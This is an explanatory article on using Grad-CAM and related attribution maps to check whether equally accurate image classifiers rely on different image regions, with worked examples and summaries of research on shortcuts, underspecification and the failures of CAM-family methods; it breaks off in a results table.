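# Comparing Grad-CAM heat maps across equally accurate image classifiers

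## Why equally accurate classifiers can rely on different parts of an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", to a picture. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and their makers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of correct labels on pictures held out of training. Two classifiers can reach the same accuracy, and even give the same label to every test picture, while one depends on the animal and the other on the ground beneath it. This difference matters when a cow appears on unfamiliar ground, such as a beach, because the classifier that depends on the ground may mislabel it. The regions on which a prediction depends are the model's spatial evidence. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common method that estimates this evidence and displays it as a heat map, an overlay showing how much credit each region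 receives for the prediction. Comparing heat maps from equally accurate classifiers can reveal that they rely on different regions.

### How a convolutional classifier produces an answer

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the output is large wherever the local pattern matches the filter. Each filter produces one channel of the layer's output, a grid of activations called a feature map. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The maps usually get coarser in later layers but keep the picture's layout, which Grad-CAM depends on. For example, the top left cell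 of a late feature map still corresponds roughly to the top left of the picture.

The end of the network combines the last feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a score of 2 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", the probability of "cow" is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%.

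A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input to a calculation. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the cow score by 0.03, the slope for that activation is 3. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a class score with respect to the feature maps, without changing the weights. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. It takes a small batch of examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. A number called the random seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the batches, so two training runs that differ only in their seeds end in different networks.

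### Rules that agree on every available picture

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most of the cows in a training set stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A network can then reach a low error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will fail on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed a similar problem with real photographs. Recognition software correctly identified cows in Alpine pastures but missed or poorly classified cows by the sea. For one seaside picture, the most confident labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

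Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, consider the extreme version of this example, in which every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background then both label every picture correctly. Held-out pictures can't distinguish them, however many there are, because they come from the same source as the training pictures and also contain no cows on sand. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would distinguish them. The gap in accuracy is proportional to the share of such exceptions in the test set, so if 10 pictures in 1,000 broke the pattern, the background classifier would score 99% and the animal classifier 100%.

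The landscape here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to stand for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with drawings of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules fit these drawings: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels, and the location. Accuracy on held-out drawings with the same pattern does not show which rule a network uses. A simple fully connected network, one without convolutional layers, learned the location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, so a model's design also limits which of the rules it can learn.

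Some shortcuts don't occupy a separate region of the image. Geirhos and colleagues also discuss a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant. The cat's shape and the elephant texture cover the same pixels, so a model that uses shape and an otherwise identical model that uses texture could produce identical heat maps. Grad-CAM comparisons are better suited to cases like the cow and the grass, where the competing cues are in different regions.

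### The Rashomon set

Statisticians knew well before modern image classifiers that many different models can fit the same data with about the same minimum error. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts but tell very different stories. One of Breiman's examples was regression, which fits an equation that predicts one quantity from others. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations will usually come within 1% of the lowest error while assigning importance to different variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect,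 and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that an analyst facing many equally good models cannot determine which one generated the data.

"About the same error" needs a number before anyone can use it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, supplied one by defining the Rashomon set for a tolerance ε:

R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε }

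Here F is the class of models being considered, the loss measures error, and f_ref is a reference model. The reference may be any benchmark, including a decision rule already in use at a hospital, though later papers usually use the best model in the class. Suppose the best network misclassifies 5.0% of images and the tolerance ε is half a percentage point. The set then includes a network with 5.4% error but not one with 5.9%. Membership depends on the choice of F and ε as much as on the data, so "equally accurate" always means having the same accuracy to within a stated tolerance.

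Fisher and colleagues measured a model's reliance on a variable by dividing its loss after scrambling that variable by its original loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. The lowest and highest ratios across the set of good models show how little or how much a good model can depend on the variable. Fisher and colleagues left computing that range for neural networks as an open problem. In practice, an investigator trains a limited number of networks and learns only about those, with no guarantee that they cover the set.

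### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the training recipe rather than on sets of models. A recipe is underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Similarly, a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

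Their experiment on photographs used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of the time, that differed only in the random seed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict how well it would do on corrupted ones. A larger network, pre-trained on far more data, reached 86.2% and showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

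The experiment used models from 2020 and measured how they behaved, not which parts of an image they relied on. A copy that does badly on pixelated images may rely on the same region as the other copies but on finer detail within it. The result does show that a random seed, which nobody chooses for its effect on the outcome, can determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar images.

D'Amour and colleagues also separate underspecification from a different problem, in which the undesirable cue improves accuracy. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, sometimes using information that the photograph did not contain, so the most accurate model had to use the ink. A search among equally accurate models may never find one that ignores such a cue, because ignoring it lowers accuracy. By contrast, when a cow is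 plainly visible on grass, the animal alone is enough to classify the image correctly, and a model that uses it can be as accurate as one that uses the background.

### Composite images and the simplicity bias

In an ordinary photograph nobody knows beforehand which regions a network will use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made pictures in which the possible answers are known. Each of their composite images joins a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, one above the other. In one class the digit is always a zero and the photograph always a car; in the other, the digit is a one and the photograph a truck. Blank borders bring the digit up to the photograph's size, 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole picture is 64 pixels high and 32 wide. The training set holds 50,000 of these and the test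 set 10,000. Either half determines the label, and a model that uses only the digit parts ways with one that uses only the photograph on combinations that the training data never contain:

| Composite image | In the training data? | Label from the digit | Label from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and car | Yes | A | A |
| One and truck | Yes | B | B |
| Zero and truck | No | A | B |
| One and car | No | B | A |

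The last two rows are disagreement images, which equally accurate models label differently. Like the picture of a cow in the desert, they can reveal that the models rely on different parts of an image.

Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional architectures on the composites, and all of them reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Replacing the photographs with random ones left the class scores essentially unchanged, while replacing the digits with random ones scrambled them. One of the architectures, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had to separate the cars from the trucks using only the photographs. The photograph fully determines the label, but this network could not recover the label perfectly from it. A comparison that treats a digit model and this photograph model as equally accurate therefore needs a tolerance of at least 4.6 percentage points.

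Simplicity bias is the tendency to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore others that predict equally well. Shah and colleagues count a feature as simpler when the best boundary for separating the classes with it has fewer straight pieces. On artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all fully predictive, networks relied only on the simple one. In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones always were, yet the networks reached only about 95% accuracy. It is less certain how far these results apply to natural photographs, because "feature" has a clear meaning only in data built from blocks. In response, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous definition and establishes the bias under it, though only for networks with a single hidden layer.

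The simplicity bias makes contrasting models harder to find. A Rashomon set may contain both digit models and photograph models, but ordinary training keeps returning digit models, whatever the seed. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) makes the problem harder by extending the composite to four blocks. Each grey picture, 64 by 64 pixels, tiles a digit (zero or one), a house number (also zero or one), an item of clothing (pullover or coat) and a vehicle (car or truck). All four blocks match the label in the 51,200 training pictures. In each of four test sets, only one block matches the label and the other three are random, so accuracy on a test set shows whether a model can use that block. Both composites serve as test cases for diversity training, which adds a penalty that makes models differ while each stays accurate.

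### Three ways for accurate models to differ

Composite images also help to distinguish three properties that tend to be lumped together as the "Rashomon effect". Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call them solution-space, predictive and decision-basis multiplicity. Solution-space multiplicity is the number of near-optimal models. Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about labels, measured as the share of inputs on which at least two of the models differ. Decision-basis multiplicity occurs when models give an input the same label on the basis of different features. For example, a digit model and a photograph model show no predictive multiplicity on an image of a zero joined to a car, because they give it the same label, but they show decision-basis multiplicity because the first uses only the zero and the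 second only the car.

None of these quantities can substitute for another. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on each of several tasks, varying either the starting weights, the order of the data or which units were randomly switched off during training. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models than varying the other two, but more disagreement about labels. Larger sets of near-optimal models did not reliably show lower agreement between explanations. Although the 50 ResNet-50 copies had almost identical accuracy, two copies gave different labels to an average of 16% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures.

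Classifiers that assign the same labels can rely on different parts of an image, a difference called decision-basis multiplicity. Comparing their accuracy or predictions cannot detect it. Apicella and colleagues estimate it with attribution methods, which assign credit for a prediction to parts of the input. They caution that agreement between the resulting maps is not a causal finding about how the models work internally.

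The procedure therefore has five steps. The first is to obtain several models that might differ and whose accuracy lies within a chosen tolerance. The second is to compute a Grad-CAM heat map from each model for the same picture and class. The third is to compare the maps, using the differences between retrained copies of one model as a baseline. The fourth is to alter the highlighted regions and check whether the class scores change. The fifth is to decide which model to keep, using knowledge of the task that the training labels don't contain.

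## Computing a Grad-CAM heat map

Computing a Grad-CAM heat map for each classifier takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, with no retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* to explain the output of almost any convolutional network. The formula leaves the user several choices that can move the highlighted region. On some networks, the method also highlights regions that have no effect on the prediction.

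### From picture to heat map

For one picture and one class, the calculation has six steps:

1. Run the picture through the network (the forward pass). Store the class score y and the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. A_k(i,j) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j.
2. Work backwards from the score to get its gradient with respect to each activation, ∂y/∂A_k(i,j).
3. Average the gradient over all Z cells of each feature map. This gives one weight per channel: α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i,j), summed over the cells.
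4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell: Σ α_k A_k(i,j), summed over the channels.
5. Replace negative totals with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The Grad-CAM map is L(i,j) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(i,j)).
6. Enlarge this coarse grid to the size of the picture, rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, and lay them over the picture as colours.

The weight α_k measures how strongly a channel contributes to the class score, and the feature map shows where in the image that channel is active. A cell in the heat map has a high value when channels that raise the class score are active there.

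Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Late convolutional layers respond to meaningful features such as parts of objects, while the fully connected layers after them lose the picture's layout. The drawback of the last convolutional layer is its low resolution. In VGG-16, a standard network of the time, it has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel picture.

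### Two models with the same score

Take a composite image with a digit on top and a photograph below. Suppose the last convolutional layer has a 2×2 grid, whose top row covers the digit and whose bottom row covers the photograph. It has two channels, with these feature maps:

- Channel 1: [[4,4],[0,0]], active only on the digit
- Channel 2: [[0,0],[2,6]], active only on the photograph

Models A and B are separate output layers, or heads, on this shared network, and each acts as a classifier. Each head multiplies the feature maps by its own weights and sums the result over the grid to get the class score. The gradient at every cell is therefore the channel's weight, so averaging it over the grid leaves it unchanged.

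| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on channel 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight on channel 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class score | 0.5 × (4 + 4) = 4 | 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 4 |
| Grad-CAM map | [[2,2],[0,0]] | [[0,0],[1,3]] |

The two models give this image the same score, but model A's heat map attributes all of it to the digit, while model B's attributes all of it to the photograph. In model B's map, the right half of the photograph contributes three times as much as the left half.

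### The earlier method, CAM

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2016. CAM works only on networks with a particular ending: global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, followed by a single fully connected layer. In such a network the class score is

y = Σ w_k × (mean of A_k over the grid),

where w_k is the final layer's weight for channel k. Changing the order of the sums gives

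y = mean over the grid of Σ w_k A_k(i,j).

The quantity inside the second mean, Σ w_k A_k(i,j), is the CAM map. Its average over the grid is the class score, apart from any constant the final layer adds, so the map shows exactly how much each cell contributed to the score.

In this kind of network the gradient is w_k/Z at every cell, so Grad-CAM's weight is also w_k/Z. Its map is the CAM map divided by Z, and rescaling the values removes this factor. (If models A and B averaged over the grid instead of summing, both scores would be 1 and both maps would be a quarter as large, with the same pattern.) *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) examines this relationship in detail and lists ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks with this ending. For these networks, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer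 is as exact as CAM until it discards the negative values.

To use CAM on other networks, researchers had to rebuild and retrain them. Selvaraju and colleagues report that a VGG-16 rebuilt this way misclassified 33.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 30.4% for the original. Grad-CAM avoids this loss of accuracy because it gets the weights from the gradient, whatever layers the network ends with.

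Dividing the score exactly among cells does not divide it exactly among patches of the picture, because each late activation depends on a wide area of pixels, often much wider than the block its cell stands for. A heat map may therefore highlight a patch of grass because of the cow standing next to it. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) measured how far evidence spreads by applying the final layer of trained ImageNet classifiers to each cell separately. In two networks that rely on attention, a mechanism for exchanging information across the picture, at least one background cell gave the object's class as its top answer in about 90% of pictures. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to between 36% and 38%, so most of the background evidence had come from the object. In three convolutional networks, the figure was 35% to 55% before the object was covered and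 25% to 35% after.

### Which layer

The formula works at any convolutional layer, but the maps usually get worse at earlier ones. An early channel might respond to edges anywhere in the picture. Grad-CAM gives that channel a single weight, so the edges of the cow and the edges of the grass are weighted equally. In a 200-layer ResNet, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but a lot wherever the grid changed size. In the earlier, finer grids, the method failed to pick out the target class.

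Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested this on 2×2 grids of photographs from four different classes. They measured what share of the positive credit for a class fell on the matching photograph. Grad-CAM did well at the last layer and very poorly at early ones. An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), also found poor results in seven convolutional networks everywhere except near the final layer.

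The last convolutional layer is therefore the sensible default, and an investigator should use it for every model in a comparison. Maps taken from the last layer of one model and a middle layer of another could differ even if the models were identical. The last layer gives coarse maps for small pictures. ResNet-50 shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of 32, so a composite 64 pixels high and 32 wide produces a grid of two cells, one above the other. This map can separate the digit from the photograph but can't show finer detail.

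### Score or probability

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score, before softmax. The alternative is to explain the probability p. With two classes, its gradient is

∂p/∂A = p(1 − p) × (∂y/∂A − ∂y′/∂A),

where y′ is the other class's score. This changes the map in two ways. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks every value when the model is confident: at a probability of 98% it is about 0.02, and at 99.99% about 0.0001. A region also gains credit if it lowers the rival score, even if it does nothing for the score of the class itself.

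The class score also has a weakness for comparing models, because its Grad-CAM map can change while the model's probabilities stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the designer of model A adds 0.5 times channel 2 to the scores of both classes. The model's answers and probabilities don't change, and the photograph still has no influence on them. But the Grad-CAM map for the class score changes from [[2,2],[0,0]] to [[2,2],[1,3]], and its brightest cell now lies on the photograph.

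Computing the heat map for the difference between the two scores, y − y′, removes this problem without the shrinking factor. Grad-CAM allows this because, as Selvaraju and colleagues note, y can be any output with a gradient. With many classes, the natural choice for y′ is the second-highest score, though another choice may give a different map.

### Which class

Grad-CAM produces a map for any class, so a map for a class doesn't mean that the model gives that class a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated this with a picture of a dog and a cat that they had altered too slightly for people to notice. VGG-16 labelled it an airliner with a probability above 99.99% and gave the dog's breed a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals.

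Karjauv's cell-by-cell scores show something similar on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The most accurate of the five networks labelled 23.3% of the photographs correctly, but in 56.9% of them the correct class scored highest in at least one cell. This test is lenient, because each photograph has many cells and only one has to be right. Still, it shows that a picture can contain evidence for the correct class that is outweighed by other evidence when the network averages the cells.

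A comparison should use the same class for every model. If both models predict "cow", their maps for "cow" show which parts of the image each model used. When the models predict different classes, mapping each model's own prediction mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the classes. Computing maps for both classes from both models separates the two effects.

### Keeping negative evidence

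Step 5 discards cells whose total is negative, meaning that part of the picture counts against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues justified this with a localisation test on ImageNet pictures. They drew a box around the largest highlighted area and checked it against the object's true position. The box was wrong 59.7% of the time with the step and 75.0% without it. When a picture contains several objects, negative values tend to mark the ones that belong to other classes.

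That result concerns finding objects, which is a different aim from comparing models. Suppose model C weights the two channels 0.5 and −0.25. Its full map is [[2,2],[−0.5,−1.5]] and its class score is 2, so the photograph cancels half of the digit's contribution. After step 5 its map is [[2,2],[0,0]], identical to model A's, even though model A ignores the photograph. Keeping the signed totals preserves this difference. Selvaraju and colleagues also offer a separate map of the opposing evidence, computed the same way but with the sign of the gradient reversed. It highlights regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class.

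Positive and negative contributions can cancel even before step 5, because step 4 adds up the channels. If one channel contributes +3 to a cell and another contributes −3, the sum is the same as if both had contributed 0.

### Rescaling and enlarging

Most software rescales each map separately, by subtracting its smallest value and dividing by its range:

(L − min L) / (max L − min L)

Rescaling sets the strongest cell in every map to 1 and the weakest to 0. This makes a single map easy to read, but it removes information that a comparison may need, including the map's overall strength. For example, a model with a weight of 0.05 on channel 1 has the map [[0.2,0.2],[0,0]], which after rescaling is the same as model A's. Selvaraju and colleagues used this strength when they treated a low maximum as a sign that the class was absent.

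Rescaling also removes any credit that all cells share. The map [[3,3],[2,2]] becomes [[1,1],[0,0]], again the same as model A's, although 40% of its credit lies on the photograph. Dividing each value by the sum instead would give [[0.3,0.3],[0.2,0.2]], which preserves each cell's share of the credit. The raw map is worth storing in either case, since nobody can recover it from the coloured overlay.

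Enlarging the grid adds a smaller distortion. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, blends neighbouring cells, so credit from the digit's row spreads across the border into the photograph. Adding up each half's credit on the coarse grid, before enlarging it, avoids this distortion.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer, a widely used alternative to the convolutional network, has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the picture into square patches and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. A stack of blocks then updates the tokens, using attention to mix information between them. Many vision transformers add a classification token, which belongs to no patch and supplies the input to the final layer. To apply Grad-CAM, a user typically sets this token aside, puts the patch tokens back into a grid, and treats each position in the list of numbers as a channel. With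 16×16-pixel patches, a 224×224-pixel picture again gives a 14×14 grid.

Computing a Grad-CAM map for a vision transformer leaves many more choices to the user than it does for a convolutional network. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, distinguish six places in each block from which to take the values. The channel weights can come from the average gradient over the patch tokens or from the gradient at the classification token alone. ViT-B/16, a standard model, has 12 blocks, so these options alone allow 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 maps for one picture and one class.

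Wall and colleagues computed such maps for a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like the negative of the expected map. In the last block, maps based on the patch tokens' gradients could be nearly blank, because only the classification token goes on to the final layer. Middle blocks often gave the most plausible maps, but choosing a block for that reason would bias a comparison. People usually call a map plausible when it covers the object, and the comparison is meant to test whether the model uses the object.

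Published papers seldom make clear which version of Grad-CAM produced their maps. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 either justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. When both models are transformers of the same design, choosing one adaptation for both before looking at any maps is a reasonable safeguard. A comparison between a transformer and a convolutional network is weaker, because the adaptation itself can make the two maps differ.

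### How averaging can mislead

Step 3 replaces all the gradients in a channel with their average. This changes nothing when the gradient is the same at every cell, as in CAM's networks. Some networks, including VGG-16, feed the last feature maps into a fully connected layer with a separate weight for each cell, so the same activation can raise the score in one position and have no effect in another.

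For example, a single channel might have an activation of 2 in all four cells and gradients of [[1,1],[0,0]], with the top row covering a digit and the bottom row covering a photograph. If the score is the sum of each activation times its gradient, it comes entirely from the top row. Grad-CAM instead multiplies each activation by the average gradient, 0.5, so its map is [[1,1],[1,1]]. The map gives the photograph as much credit as the digit, even though the model ignores the photograph.

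Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping) to correct this. It skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

H(i,j) = Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i,j) × A_k(i,j)

In the example this gives [[2,2],[0,0]], with all the credit in the top row.

Averaging can also hide evidence. Suppose the activations are [[4,4],[1,1]] and the gradients are [[1,1],[−1,−1]]. The top row adds 8 to the score and the bottom row subtracts 2, giving 6, but the gradients average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. HiResCAM gives [[4,4],[−1,−1]]. Draelos and Carin show a photograph for which the Grad-CAM map suggests that the model recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while the HiResCAM map also highlights other parts of the picture.

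### Regions the network could not see

Two groups built networks in which part of the picture provably cannot affect the score, so any credit a heat map gives that part is an error. Rao and colleagues again arranged four photographs in a 2×2 picture, this time with the same class at the top left and bottom right. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own head, so the score for the top left photograph depended only on that photograph. Grad-CAM at the last layer still highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. The same channels were active in both, and Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it could not distinguish them. Multiplying each activation at that layer by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, put almost all the credit on the correct photograph.

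In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a classifier that could not use the bottom part of an image. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16 and trained the network on ImageNet. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed at zero every weight attached to the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps. The remaining 5 rows also respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, were unable to influence the output. The restricted network was still a realistic classifier, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 71.5% for an unrestricted copy.

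The test pictures had an animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. In one set of 100, each picture combined the top of one ImageNet photograph with the bottom of another. A second set of 100 came from an image generator prompted for one animal stacked on another, and these pictures had no visible seam. For each heat map, Taimeskhanov and colleagues squared the values, summed them and took the square root, once for the invisible part and once for the whole map. The table gives the result for the invisible part as a percentage of the result for the whole map, averaged over the pictures. All the methods except HiResCAM use one weight per channel and differ in how they set it.

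| Method | How it weights a channel | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active cells more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Score when only the channel's active areas stay visible | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights that maximise the masked picture's score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
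| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score on switching the channel off | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A uniform map, which gives no information about location, would score 49 on this measure, because the strip covers 24% of the picture and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 is less than half of that, but still far from the correct answer of zero. The results also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which replace the gradient with a direct test of each channel, did only slightly better, which suggests that the error comes from giving each channel a single weight.

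Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyzed a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer that ignores the lower half of its input. They proved that if the network has more than 20 filters and random weights, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the picture isn't blank, including in the ignored half. With random weights, the total in step 4 is as likely to be negative as positive, and step 5 keeps only the positive totals, so the expected value has to be above zero. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence than the trained network that the problem occurs in practice.

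These failures can occur only where the gradient varies across a feature map. In an ordinary ResNet, the gradient is the same at every cell of each final feature map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree there, and either method can be used to compare two such networks at that layer. For VGG-style networks, or at any earlier layer, computing both maps is a quick check, and a large difference between them is a reason to distrust the Grad-CAM map.

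### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin's proof covers networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The class score y is then a sum of weights times activations, plus a constant b. The gradient of y with respect to an activation is that activation's weight, so each cell's HiResCAM value is its contribution to the score, and the values add up to y − b.

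With several fully connected layers, or at earlier convolutional layers, this accounting no longer holds. HiResCAM still assigns zero to a cell that has no effect on the score, since the gradient there is zero. But it may also assign zero to a cell that matters. Suppose later layers cap a cell's contribution at 1, and its activation is 5. A small change in the activation doesn't change the score, so the gradient and the HiResCAM value are both zero, yet removing the activation would lower the score by 1.

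HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells of the feature maps, not to pixels. In the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, HiResCAM left the bottom 61% of the picture blank, although only the bottom 24% was invisible to the network. The other 37% could influence the prediction through activations in the rows above. A blank region in a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that those pixels have no effect on the prediction.

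Draelos and Carin also compared the methods on natural photographs with 20 classes of object, using versions of ResNet and DenseNet without global average pooling so that the maps could differ. They measured the distance between each map and the locations that the model had used. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, because in these networks its map is the calculation that defines those locations. Grad-CAM's distance was above zero for every class, with averages from 0.63 to 3.03.

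Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps and collected 3,750 judgements. For most classes, the workers more often rated the Grad-CAM map as larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM one in 14%. Grad-CAM also did better at outlining objects. A tidy map that covers the whole animal may come from Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, so a model that uses only part of the animal, or something beside it, can appear to rely on more of the animal than it does.

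HiResCAM remains in use. For example, *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) uses class activation maps to choose which parts of a training image to cover, instead of covering random parts.

### Other attribution methods

Four other methods often appear alongside the CAM family:

- Input gradients take the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel, which gives a detailed but noisy map.
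- Integrated gradients average those slopes along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiply by the change in each pixel.
- Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the class score falls.
- SHAP credits a region with the average change in the score when that region joins varying combinations of the others.

Some of the apparent differences between these methods come from the layer at which they are applied. Input gradients and integrated gradients normally start from the pixels, while Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is an easier task. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients at that same layer, it located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did. Occlusion is slower because it needs a new forward pass for every patch, and its result depends on the patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues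 tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

All of these methods have difficulty showing that a classifier relied on the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a small network that sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. On an image without one, integrated gradients for the class "no green pixel" highlighted the pixels of other colours and did not reveal that green mattered. The green pixel's role was visible only when the attribution for the same class was computed on an image that contained one, where the pixel counted as negative evidence. Standard Grad-CAM would remove this evidence in step 5, so finding it requires both the signed map and an image from the other class.

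## How much retraining or a new architecture changes the evidence

The easiest way to obtain several accurate classifiers is to repeat the same training with different random seeds. Another is to use a different architecture, often by downloading a pre-trained network. Retraining reliably changes the fine detail of attribution maps, but there is much less evidence that it changes which region of the picture a model relies on. A new architecture usually makes a larger difference, partly because some networks need more of the picture than others to reach the same answer.

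### Telling retrained models apart by their maps

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks while varying only the random seed, the order of the training data or the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used the MNIST digits and a set of 77,483 chest X-rays, which the networks classified by whether the patient had oedema, a build-up of fluid. They computed attribution maps for each retrained network with SHAP and integrated gradients.

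To compare two copies, they pooled the maps from both and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify which copy each map came from. If its accuracy is M, the separability S of the two copies and the consistency C of the whole group are

S = 2 × |M − 0.5|

C = 1 − (average of S over all pairs of copies)

If the classifier can only guess, M is 0.5, separability is 0 and consistency is 1. For two digit networks that differed only in their seeds, M was 0.975. Their separability is therefore 2 × (0.975 − 0.5) = 0.95, and a group containing only this pair has a consistency of 0.05. Across all six pairs of four such networks, M ranged from 0.973 to 0.979.

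| Model | Task | Task accuracy | Consistency (SHAP) | Consistency (integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 | – |
| Fully connected network | Digits | 98.1% | 0.07 | – |
| Convolutional network, two layers | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0 | – |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99.1% | 0.22 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
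| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 | – |

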